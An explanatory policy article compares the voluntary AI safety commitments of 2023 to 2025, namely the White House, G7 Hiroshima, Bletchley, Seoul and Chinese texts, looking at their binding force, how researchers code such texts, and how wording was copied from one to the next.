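# The voluntary AI commitments of 2023 to 2025 compared

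## The four main pledges and how each was made

Voluntary AI commitments are public promises by AI developers to test, secure and report on their systems in ways that the law does not require. Between July 2023 and February 2025, governments gathered several sets of these promises from overlapping groups of companies. Four texts matter most: the White House commitments of July 2023, the G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023, the statement on safety testing from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024. The four differ in form, and two of them contain few, if any, promises by companies. The UK government still treated them roughly as one growing body of promises when it announced the Seoul text in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), where it listed the other three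 as foundations.

### What a government-brokered commitment is

In a government-brokered commitment, a government brings companies together, agrees on a text with them or writes one for them, and announces the result. The Associated Press described the White House commitments as "brokered" on the day they came out, in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (Fortune, 2023).

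Voluntary approaches have a long record in environmental policy, where the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, sorts them into three types. A policy briefing from University College Dublin defines these as commitments that polluters make on their own, agreements that industry and public authorities formally negotiate, and schemes that public authorities develop. The AI texts fit these types fairly well. The White House and Seoul commitments come closest to negotiated agreements, and the Hiroshima code is a scheme that public authorities drew up. The Bletchley statement fits none of the three because it is a record of a meeting.

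All four pledges are soft law, meaning rules that set expectations without being legally enforceable. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that a company can, without penalty, decline to take part, say it is taking part and do nothing, do only some of what it promised, or do all of it in a way that outsiders cannot check. They also see advantages in soft law, because companies can try different ways of meeting the same promise, and countries with very different legal systems can align their expectations without first aligning their laws.

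### Four texts in ten months

On 21 July 2023, President Biden convened seven companies at the White House, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and announced that his administration had "secured" voluntary commitments from them. That day's fact sheet is preserved as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. According to the fact sheet, the President and Vice President had met the chief executives of four AI companies in May, and the administration had since consulted 20 other governments about the commitments.

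The commitments themselves are in a four-page document of roughly 1,600 words, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. It has eight numbered promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies promise:

- to do red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm;
- to share information about risks with one another and with governments;
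- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model (whoever holds them can run it);
- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to mark AI-generated sound and images, for instance with a watermark or with provenance data, which is information attached to a file that records where it came from and whether AI made it;
- to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
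- to research risks to society;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The document does not name any companies. Their names are in the fact sheet, so readers need both to know who promised what.

The promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, which excluded GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. This was an early attempt to define what people now call a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the most capable level of its day. Each of the texts sets that threshold at a different level.

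The administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies meant to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. For the September round, the White House issued a slightly different second version, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which changed the scope clause and added some qualifications, including that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role. Wang and colleagues note that President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments.

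The second text came from the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, under Japan's presidency. On 30 October 2023 its leaders issued a statement, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists all three in *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). The code, titled *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, sets out eleven actions in eight pages. It covers much of the same ground as the White House text, with additions such as technical standards and the protection of personal data and copyright.

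The G7, by contrast, issued its code as an invitation. The code offers "voluntary guidance" for organisations that develop the most advanced systems, including universities, charities and public bodies as well as companies. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders "welcome" the code and "call on" developers to commit to applying it. No company signed the code when the leaders adopted it, and the leaders did not name any.

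Three days later, on 2 November 2023, the UK published the third text. It came from the second day of the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. That day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from nine AI companies (ten, counting Google DeepMind separately from Google) to discuss testing the next generation of models before and after release. *Safety Testing* (2023), subtitled "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", summarises the session in about 800 words. A chair's statement is a standard diplomatic form in which whoever chairs a meeting records what the participants discussed and where they seemed to agree, and nobody signs it. It is separate from the better-known Bletchley Declaration, which countries agreed among themselves.

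The most definite item in the statement is the UK's own launch of an AI safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models of 2024. Other governments, including Canada's, have since founded their own institutes.

The Seoul commitments followed on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit that the UK and South Korea co-hosted. They run to about 900 words in AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This time the text opens with the names of the signatories, 16 organisations from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, under three outcomes: that companies manage severe risks, that they are accountable for doing so, and that outsiders can see how they do it. Governments signed a separate document at the same summit, the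 Seoul Declaration, which is easy to confuse with the companies' text.

The new element at Seoul, in May 2024, was a commitment by each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) as protocols for how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks and what it will do to reduce them. The frameworks centre on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a company must act or stop. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the Seoul text drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, so those three had done the main piece of work before they promised it.

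The UK government added four more companies to the list on its official page for the commitments on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai. The deadline for publishing a framework was the following week.

| Text | Host and date | Length | Form | Typical verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | United States, 21 July 2023 | 4 pages, about 1,600 words | Eight promises by named companies | "commit", "agree", "will" |
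| Hiroshima code | G7, 30 October 2023 | 8 pages | Eleven recommended actions for any developer of advanced AI; no signatures at adoption | "should", "are encouraged" |
| Bletchley testing statement | United Kingdom, 2 November 2023 | About 800 words | Chair's account of a meeting | "recognised", "acknowledged", "plan" |
| Seoul commitments | United Kingdom and South Korea, 21 May 2024 | About 900 words | Promises by named companies, plus a duty to publish a safety framework by February 2025 | "undertake", "commit", "will" |

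### What the verbs decide

A company can break a promise only if the text contains one and the company made it. The four texts differ more on these two points than in their subject matter.

In the White House text, companies "commit to establishing" bounties, contests or prizes for people who find flaws in AI systems, or to adding AI systems to their existing bounty programmes. In the G7 code, organisations "are encouraged to consider, for example, facilitating" reports of flaws from outsiders, with bounties as one possible means. A White House signatory that never opened a bounty programme to its newest models has broken its commitment. It is hard to see how a developer could break the G7 sentence, since considering the idea and rejecting it would be enough to comply.

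Most of the code uses "should" and "are encouraged", but in four places it says that organisations "commit" to pay attention to a list of risks, to work with others on reducing them, to do safety research, and to invest in tools for mitigation. This wording seems to come from the White House text. The code had no signatories in October 2023, so these statements commit an organisation only once it chooses to endorse the code. Only the G7 governments bound themselves when the code was published; they "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools.

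The participants at Bletchley are named, but they held discussions rather than making firm pledges. The chair reports that they "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, "acknowledged" that developers have a responsibility to devise and carry out safety testing, and "expressed the shared ambition" of putting the outcomes into practice. The word "commit" does not occur in the UK government statement. A company that acknowledges a responsibility to test has described how it sees its role, and the statement might embarrass it if it then released an untested model. But it has not specified which models it will test, when it will test them, or which outsiders it will give access. Even the governments mostly "plan" to do things, and in some passages they "will plan" to. What the companies agreed to at Bletchley has been disputed ever since, and official descriptions have not helped.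 On 21 May 2024 a UK government press release described "groundbreaking agreements" with companies there, while the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), issued by world leaders the same day, referred only to a chair's statement.

The White House commitments also have weaknesses. The signatories "commit to publish reports" on significant new models, but the commitments list only what those reports "should" contain, so a report with little detail arguably keeps the promise. The signatories also "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, and it is hard to say what would count as failing to do so. Wang and colleagues point out that only the promise on public reporting obliges a company to publish anything about how it is keeping its commitments. A company could fully meet most of the others without leaving any public evidence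 that it had.

The Seoul text is stronger on this point. The companies "undertake" to develop their models responsibly and to demonstrate it by publishing a framework, so anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published one. The text also has the most demanding sentence in any of the four pledges, in which organisations "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others only "as appropriate", so a signatory has in effect promised to write its own rules and follow them. The signatories also reserve the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain the change in public.

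### Smaller pledges of the period

Canada launched a voluntary code for generative AI, based on six principles, on 27 September 2023. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) called the code a "critical bridge" to a law then before parliament. The code had 46 signatories by the time the government published *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025).

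Technology companies signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. There were twenty signatories, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The pledge was the companies' own, and its steps ran only to the end of that year.

On 12 September 2024, the White House (2024) announced that Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI would guard their models against producing sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. It said these five companies and Common Crawl, which supplies web data, would also guard their datasets against such material.

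More than a hundred companies became the first signatories of the EU AI Pact on 25 September 2024 (European Commission, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges*, 2024). They agreed to start preparing for the EU's AI Act before its duties took effect. The Commission's page for the Pact describes the pledges as "not legally binding".

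## How researchers compare texts of this kind

The standard way to compare policy texts is content analysis, in which researchers sort passages into categories under written rules and count the results. Its advantage over close reading is that others can apply the same rules and check whether they get the same results. One weakness when comparing voluntary pledges is that the easiest thing to count is whether a text mentions a topic, and two texts that mention the same topic can contain very different commitments.

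### From documents to counts

Researchers first choose which documents to compare. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed AI ethics guidelines when no single database of them existed. They worked through four web pages of links, searched Google with six phrases and followed citations until they found nothing new, which gave them 84 documents. They could read five European languages, and no individual African or South American country appears in their set. Anyone comparing a handful of government-brokered pledges avoids most of these difficulties, but still has to decide which version of each text to use.

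Researchers then divide each text into units, which can be whole documents, sentences or single claims. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), a hand-coded study of policy texts on copyright and AI training, uses "meaning units" because a single sentence in a legal provision may contain a duty, who bears it and the justification for it. One sentence near the start of the Seoul text contains eight separate undertakings, from red-teaming to helping with the world's greatest challenges, and coding by sentence instead of by clause would count them as one item.

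Researchers next write a codebook, a list of categories with definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases. Some choose the categories before reading the documents. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, for example, took eight categories from earlier literature on responsible innovation. Others, including Jobin and colleagues, develop categories from what they find in the documents. Fixed categories make comparison easier but can miss topics the researchers did not expect.

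Ideally, two people code the same text independently, measure how often they agree, and discuss the differences. If a vague definition caused a disagreement, they rewrite the definition. Published studies often do less. In the Jobin survey, one researcher tagged all the relevant text, applying 3,457 codes, and a second helped only to group the codes. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, divided 200 documents among their team, and one member then reviewed everyone's work. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* had no agreement test and describes its category boundaries as "one informed and auditable reading".

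The last step is counting. The counts describe only the wording of the pledges, so they cannot show whether a company did what it promised. That requires other evidence, such as the scores Wang and colleagues gave companies using a 30-indicator rubric.

### What the studies of AI principles found

The best-known counts predate the 2023 pledges. Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. The documents also differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out, although the survey is often remembered for the apparent convergence. On transparency, for instance, some documents called for developers to disclose source code, and others the limits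 of a system or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits, while private companies mostly proposed technical fixes.

In 2020, Fjeld and colleagues identified eight themes in a smaller set of 36 documents. Corrêa and colleagues report that fairness appeared in every one of these documents, and privacy and accountability each in 97%. The documents agreed less on privacy than the 97% suggests. That figure includes both a Chinese white paper, which mentioned that AI could gather more information about people than they had consented to share, and an Indian strategy paper, which said the public should understand enough to give real consent.

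Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents from 37 countries and identified 17 principles in them. They also coded each document's normative strength as either legally binding or non-binding. They classed 98% as non-binding, and all four of the main AI pledges would fall into that group too. A separate category is somewhat more helpful because it distinguishes recommendations (56% of the set) from self-regulation and voluntary commitments (24%). But it applies to whole documents, so it doesn't capture firm clauses in a soft text, such as the four places where the Hiroshima code says that organisations "commit" to something.

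### AGORA and its tags

AGORA, the archive that holds copies of several of the pledges, is a more recent attempt to do this at scale. Researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities run it. It is still growing, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) reached version 1.30 in June. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes the method. The codebook has 77 codes in five groups: risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives to comply, and areas of application. An annotator reads the whole text and marks each code that applies anywhere in it. A second annotator then reviews the text and discusses disagreements with the first.

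The second annotator can see the first one's answers, so the two do not code independently. Arnold and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which two pairs of annotators, with nobody in common, coded the same 21 documents. Raw agreement would have overstated how well the pairs agreed, because most codes do not apply to most documents. Two annotators who each chose eight tags and had none in common would still agree on 61 of the 77 codes, or 79%. One of the statistics they report, Gwet's AC1, is meant for lopsided data like this. Overall it was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is good, but for individual codes it went as low as 0.43, which is poor.

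The G7's Hiroshima code is the least demanding of the three texts, even though AGORA assigns it the most governance strategies. It has 14, compared with 8 for the White House commitments and 6 for the Seoul commitments.

Much of the gap probably comes from length. A code applies if a single passage justifies it, so a text of eight pages has more chances to receive tags than one of about 900 words. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that longer documents may have many tags and that it may be unclear which passage justifies each one. The definitions also don't account for how strongly a text is worded. The code for evaluation, for example, covers "Requiring, encouraging, etc." the systematic evaluation of AI systems, so an order to test a model and a suggestion to test it get the same tag.

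Two of the entries also have problems. The AGORA entry for the White House commitments contains the fact sheet of 21 July 2023 instead of the four-page document with the commitments themselves. The fact sheet condenses each promise into a few lines, and much of the rest describes what the administration was doing, including $140 million for research institutes. AGORA tells its annotators to consider only a text's operative parts, so the passages about the administration should not have been tagged, but the details missing from the promises could not be tagged either. The tags in the Seoul entry are marked as awaiting review by a second editor, so the 6 is one person's reading.

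### Language models as coders

Hand coding is slow, and researchers increasingly use language models instead. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then mapped more than 950 AGORA texts by risk, sector and other concepts. A later round covered over 1,000 texts, according to CSET, the Georgetown centre behind AGORA.

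This project scores coverage from 1 to 3, an improvement on yes or no. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) explains that to earn "good coverage", a document must refer to a subject clearly and specifically and describe it in several sentences. The score still measures how much a text says, so a long, weak passage can outscore a short, firm one. The models also seem to overstate coverage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that this happens when governance-related language is present. Voluntary pledges consist almost entirely of such language, so the models may be especially likely to overstate their coverage. An older version of the Initiative's page also told readers to disregard the result for "governance failure", because the model had misunderstood the category.

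The most direct test of how well AI models compare policy documents comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five models compare a British research agenda with nine other policy documents under 15 headings and rate the similarity under each heading from 0 to 5. Three human experts did the same for two of the nine pairs. The experts' scores were close to one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by between 1 and 2 points on average, a large difference on this scale. The models disagreed with one another most about provenance data and watermarks.

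The result may be off in either direction. The experts judged summaries written by a model, which may have made them agree more than they would have if they had read the original documents. But all five models tested were open-weight models from 2025, and today's best would probably do better. Semitsu and colleagues also assign a 0 whenever either document has nothing under a heading, so a low score can mean that two texts conflict or that one of them doesn't address the topic. None of the four main pledges was among the ten documents.

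Other studies from 2026 control the models more closely. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) gave a model the full text of 49 governance documents and told it to use only the exact code names in the codebook. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) marks whether a model helped to extract each coded record, and two researchers check records with low confidence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calibrated a model on 91 policies, ran it on 883 AGORA documents and spot-checked the results against AGORA's tags. However, it left out documents from private companies, and AGORA classes both the White House and Seoul texts as company documents.

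### One clause, coded for presence and for strength

The clause on outsiders who find flaws in a model shows how much depends on the codebook. The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts all have one. (The Bletchley testing statement, as a record of a meeting, stays out of the comparison.)

If the code is "the text addresses the reporting of flaws by people outside the company", all three texts get a yes and the analyst reports complete agreement.

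The codebook could also cover the verb, the conditions and the evidence. It might score the verb on four levels: 3 for a promise to do a specific thing, 2 for a promise to pursue an aim by any means the company chooses, 1 for "should", and 0 for an invitation to consider doing something. The White House text needs two rows because the full commitments and the fact sheet differ.

| Text | Present? | Verb and level | Means named | Conditions | What an outsider could check |
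|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, full commitments | Yes | "commit to establishing": 3 | Bounties, contests or prizes, or adding AI to an existing bounty programme | Only models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023 | Whether a programme exists and covers the newest models |
| White House, fact sheet | Yes | "commit to facilitating": 2 | A "reporting mechanism" | None stated | Whether there is a way to report flaws |
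| Seoul commitments | Yes | "affirm their commitment": 2 | None | Frontier models only | Whether the company offers any incentive |
| Hiroshima code | Yes | "encouraged to consider": 0 | Bounties, contests or prizes, as examples | "for example", "where appropriate" | Almost nothing |

As the verbs alone suggested, a company can break the White House promise but can hardly break the G7 sentence. Outsiders can also check whether a company has kept the White House promise, since a bounty only works if they know about it.

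Two careful coders could still disagree about some of these cells. The Hiroshima code also says that reporting mechanisms "should be accessible to a diverse set of stakeholders", where appropriate. If the rule is to score the strongest sentence in a passage, the code's score rises to 1. The Seoul clause is harder to score because companies commit to implementing current best practices, including "to incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". One coder might read this as a promise to offer incentives, and another as a promise to follow best practice, whatever that turns out to be. On the first reading, the commitment is stronger than the one in the fact sheet, since a company can facilitate reports with an email address, while an incentive requires some kind of reward.

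The position of the Seoul clause also matters, which a coder would miss by reading the clause in isolation. It comes before the eight numbered paragraphs, and the promise of public transparency in paragraph VII covers only paragraphs I to VI. The safety framework that each company promised to publish must focus on severe risks. A Seoul signatory could therefore publish a complete framework and report on every numbered commitment without mentioning how it treats outsiders who find flaws.

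The two White House rows show how AGORA's choice of text makes coding less accurate. A coder working from the fact sheet would record a promise to make reporting easier and would have no reason to look for a bounty programme. The coder would also miss that the commitment covers only new models, because the fact sheet refers to the companies' "AI systems". The summary is thus weaker than the real commitment in one respect and broader in another, and a single tag for presence doesn't record either difference.

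## How the wording passed from one text to the next

Much of the agreement between the pledges comes from copying. The G7 and Seoul texts reuse the headings of the White House commitments of July 2023, and in places whole sentences. This matters when counting topics, because a promise that appears in three texts may reflect one drafting decision that was copied twice.

### The White House's own second version

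The White House was the first to rework its text, when eight more companies joined in September 2023. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Several were not competing to build the most powerful general-purpose models. For example, Nvidia mostly sold chips, and Scale AI prepared training data for other developers.

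The edits suit companies like these. The White House changed only the introduction and the first two items, leaving items 3 to 8 word for word the same. It added to the introduction that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles", and that how a company ranks and manages risks depends on what each system can do. It also changed the scope clause.

Item 1, on red-teaming, lists five areas that companies must examine in both versions, from weapons to bias. The September version adds "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which is probably the edit with the most practical effect. July signatories had to give all five areas significant attention for every major release in scope, while a September signatory could skip biological weapons for a model that only edits photographs. That seems reasonable, but the company decides what is relevant.

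Items 1 and 2 also gained the phrase "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The phrase has limited effect. In item 1, it is part of a sentence about what companies "understand", two sentences before the actual commitment to red-teaming. In item 2, it qualifies what an information-sharing forum "can" do, which was already optional. It may have reassured companies such as Salesforce and Palantir, whose products handle their customers' data.

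The September document has no preface, so it lacks the July call for "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The September fact sheet is also slightly softer. The July version refers to the "insidiousness and prevalence" of bias and discrimination shown by AI's track record, and the September version changes this phrase to "potential magnitude and prevalence".

### From eight promises to eleven actions

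On 7 September 2023, five days before the White House released its second version, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) published ten draft principles for developers of advanced AI. Eight of them match the eight White House items, often under nearly the same heading. The White House had asked companies to tell the public about each model's limitations and its "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", for example, and the ministers changed little of this wording. The other two principles concern risk management plans and technical standards. The ministers also promised to keep considering copyright and data protection, which became the eleventh action in October.

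The finished G7 code has far more detail than the ministers' draft, and much of that detail is also American. Three passages are close enough to rule out coincidence:

- **Insider threats.** In both texts, developers should set up a detection programme that matches the protection of their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The two sentences share a run of 20 words.
- **Provenance data.** Both texts ask for a label that names the service or model behind a piece of content, and both let developers leave the user out of it.
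- **Test areas.** The code lists the White House's five areas in the same order, then adds threats to democratic values and human rights, and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city". It also widens some of the original five, for instance by adding nuclear weapons to biological, chemical and radiological ones.

The entry on cyberattacks is the strongest evidence of borrowing. The White House text included an aside that hacking skills can also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The G7 drafters renamed the entry "Offensive cyber capabilities" but kept the aside, even though it fits the new heading poorly. The two entries share 27 consecutive words. Two groups working separately could easily both decide to test for hacking skills, but they would be unlikely to write the same aside.

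The code also refers to "organizations making these commitments", although it had no signatories. The phrase comes directly from the White House's "companies making this commitment". The drafters did remove one obviously national detail, the reference to a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

The code repeats eight items from the White House text and adds three, and its second action is much broader than the item it replaces. Under that action, developers should monitor their systems for misuse and incidents after release, where the White House had mainly asked them to reward outsiders who find flaws. Among the additions, developers should publish their policies for governing AI and managing risk. The other two additions encourage them to help develop international technical standards, and to manage the quality of training data and put safeguards in place for privacy and copyright.

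The code is also more heavily qualified. It uses "as appropriate" or a close variant about fifteen times, whereas "as appropriate" occurs twice in the July commitments.

### How much the White House influenced the G7

The US government said that it wanted this outcome. A week after the July announcement, Secretary of State Blinken and Commerce Secretary Raimondo wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the United States would work through the Hiroshima process "to expand and internationalise these commitments". AGORA's copy of the July fact sheet likewise states that the commitments should "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the process. The administration had consulted 20 countries, including the other six G7 members and South Korea, which later co-hosted the Seoul summit.

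However, some of those governments may have contributed wording to the July text, in which case some of the language the G7 later adopted was originally its own. The September edits may also reflect G7 influence, since they include "AI actors", a phrase the G7 ministers had used five days earlier.

Companies also linked the G7 code to the White House commitments. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI, one of the seven July signatories, wrote that the code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July". This is weak evidence about the drafting, because a company that had already signed one text had an interest in presenting the next as a continuation. Anthropic was more neutral. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) quotes the company as supporting the code "alongside the White House Commitments".

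The European Union has a competing claim. At a meeting on 31 May 2023, seven weeks before the White House announcement, Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission promised a draft voluntary code "within the next weeks". The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023) reports that she said it could include watermarking and external audits. The EU and the United States planned to present the code to G7 leaders as a joint proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023). When the G7 adopted its code in October, the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* traced the Commission's work on it to the May meeting.

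The code also draws on older sources. It cites the OECD's 2019 AI principles, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, find that the code "builds upon and aligns closely with existing policies across G7 members".

These accounts are compatible if the code's topics and its wording came from different sources. Vestager's plans, the OECD principles or national policies could each explain why the code covers watermarks or transparency, but none of them explains the 27 words on hacking. The White House text is by far the most likely source for the passages that match word for word, unless both sets of drafters worked from an earlier document that neither published.

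Two texts can share the same wording and still ask for different things. The 20 words on insider threats are part of a promise in the White House text but only advice in the G7 code. Copying also doesn't show that each G7 government had examined the idea and found it sound. They may have had a usable text and little time, since they had set themselves a deadline of the end of the year.

### The UK list, and the two halves of the Seoul text

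The UK drew up its own list while the G7 was still drafting its code. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), the Technology Secretary asked leading companies in September 2023 to publish their safety policies. The list had nine headings by 5 October, the date of the letter reproduced in Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). The government published its explanation of the nine headings on 27 October, three days before the G7 released its code. The government linked to the policies of seven companies, the same seven that had made the White House commitments in July.

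The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) acknowledges that it drew on the White House commitments, describing six of its nine processes as ones that "many leading companies committed to in July 2023". These six cover seven of the White House items, because the UK combined public reporting with information sharing. The UK text leaves out the promise to build AI that helps with great challenges.

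The other three processes are new:

- responsible capability scaling, in which a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and what safeguards it needs at each level, and prepares to pause if they are not ready;
- preventing and monitoring misuse;
- controls on training data, and audits of it.

The UK government said in its press release that several companies were already putting capability scaling into action, and it did not claim to have invented the idea. Its paper offers "a potential menu", and the government did not ask anyone to promise capability scaling, nor was it "suggesting or mandating any particular combination".

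Similar labels can be misleading, as with the item on training data. The UK's "data input controls" are for finding and removing material that could make a model more dangerous. The G7's "data input measures", published the same week, are about bias, privacy and copyright.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 draw on both the White House text and the UK list. Their second paragraph, in AGORA's copy, repeats all eight White House headings in a single sentence and in the original order, which the G7 had rearranged. One of them, to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", is unchanged. The spelling is further evidence of borrowing: the text uses the British "organisations" throughout, but the sentence repeating the headings has "incentivize" and "prioritize". Where the White House text wanted AI to address "society's greatest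 challenges", the Seoul text has "the world's", which probably comes from the G7's Hiroshima code.

The Seoul text keeps the White House headings but drops almost everything under them, including the bounties, the insider-threat programme and the provenance identifier. It also shortens several headings, removing the endings that mentioned fairness, bias, discrimination and privacy, and none of those four words appears anywhere else in the text.

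The eight numbered paragraphs that follow draw more on the UK list. Under responsible capability scaling, the UK set out seven practices, starting with risk assessment and going on to thresholds, safeguards for each threshold, preparations to pause, sharing details with governments, and internal accountability. The Seoul paragraphs cover the same ground in nearly the same order. Most of the wording is new, but the definition of frontier AI is almost identical in both. The UK had also suggested that companies tell governments "how, if at all, third parties are involved" in managing risk, and in paragraph VIII the companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part. The UK co-hosted the summit, so its officials presumably had their own paper to refer to.

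By this count, the Seoul text has eight repeated promises and eight numbered ones. Some of the numbered ones also have forerunners in the Hiroshima code, which already included requests for developers to assess risks across a system's whole life, contribute to standards and publish their risk policies. Thresholds set in advance appear in the UK list, but not in the White House text or the Hiroshima code. Very few of the ideas in the Seoul text were therefore new. The change was that 16 companies signed up to what the UK had offered as a list of options, and accepted a date for publishing the results.

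### The Chinese safety commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed six AI safety commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that China's industry ministry guides, organised the commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open about their models, and do safety research. The English text is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

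The table compares the eight White House items with the later texts.

| White House item, July 2023 | UK list, October 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Process 2 | Action 1; list of test areas copied and extended | Paragraph 2, for "severe and novel threats" | Commitment II |
| 2. Sharing information on risks | Process 3 | Action 4; adds incident reports | Paragraph 2, without details | None |
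| 3. Protecting unreleased model weights | Process 4 | Action 6; insider-threat wording copied | Paragraph 2, heading unchanged | Partly, in IV; weights not mentioned |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Process 5 | Action 2, as an option | Paragraph 2, without bounties | None |
| 5. Marking AI-generated sound and images | Process 6 | Action 7; identifier wording copied | Paragraph 2, without watermarks or provenance | None |
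| 6. Public reports on models | Process 3 | Action 3 | Paragraph 2, without fairness and bias | Commitment V |
| 7. Research on risks to society | Process 7 | Action 8 | Paragraph 2, without bias and privacy | Commitment VI |
| 8. AI for great challenges | None | Action 9 | Paragraph 2 | Commitment VI |
| *Main additions* | Capability scaling, misuse monitoring, data controls | Risk policies, standards, data and copyright; monitoring in action 2 | Paragraphs I to VIII | Safety teams, data security, wider infrastructure security |

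Singer (2025) compared the Chinese and Seoul texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He found similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and safety organisation, with "sometimes identical language", and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired the Chinese commitments directly. The Chinese companies had at least an opportunity to draw on the Seoul text. Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, and one of those companies, Zhipu, signed both texts.

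Singer also points out differences. The Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure security, and it includes a line on safety measures for open-source releases, where Chinese companies are strong. The Seoul text is mainly about red lines, and the Chinese text has no equivalent. Its closest provision is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but it doesn't state what a company does when a model exceeds one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

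Identical language is weaker evidence of borrowing here than between two English texts, because a translator who knows the Seoul commitments may well reuse their vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both safety and security, and English versions of the commitments vary in which they use. Some of the resemblance is also present in the Chinese original. Its sentence on transparency covers a model's functions, suitable fields of use and limitations, much like the White House heading on public reports. But that heading had been public for well over a year, and Chinese drafters could have come across it in several ways. The alliance also had its own precedent, an industry pledge on self-discipline that its working groups produced in 2019 and 2020.

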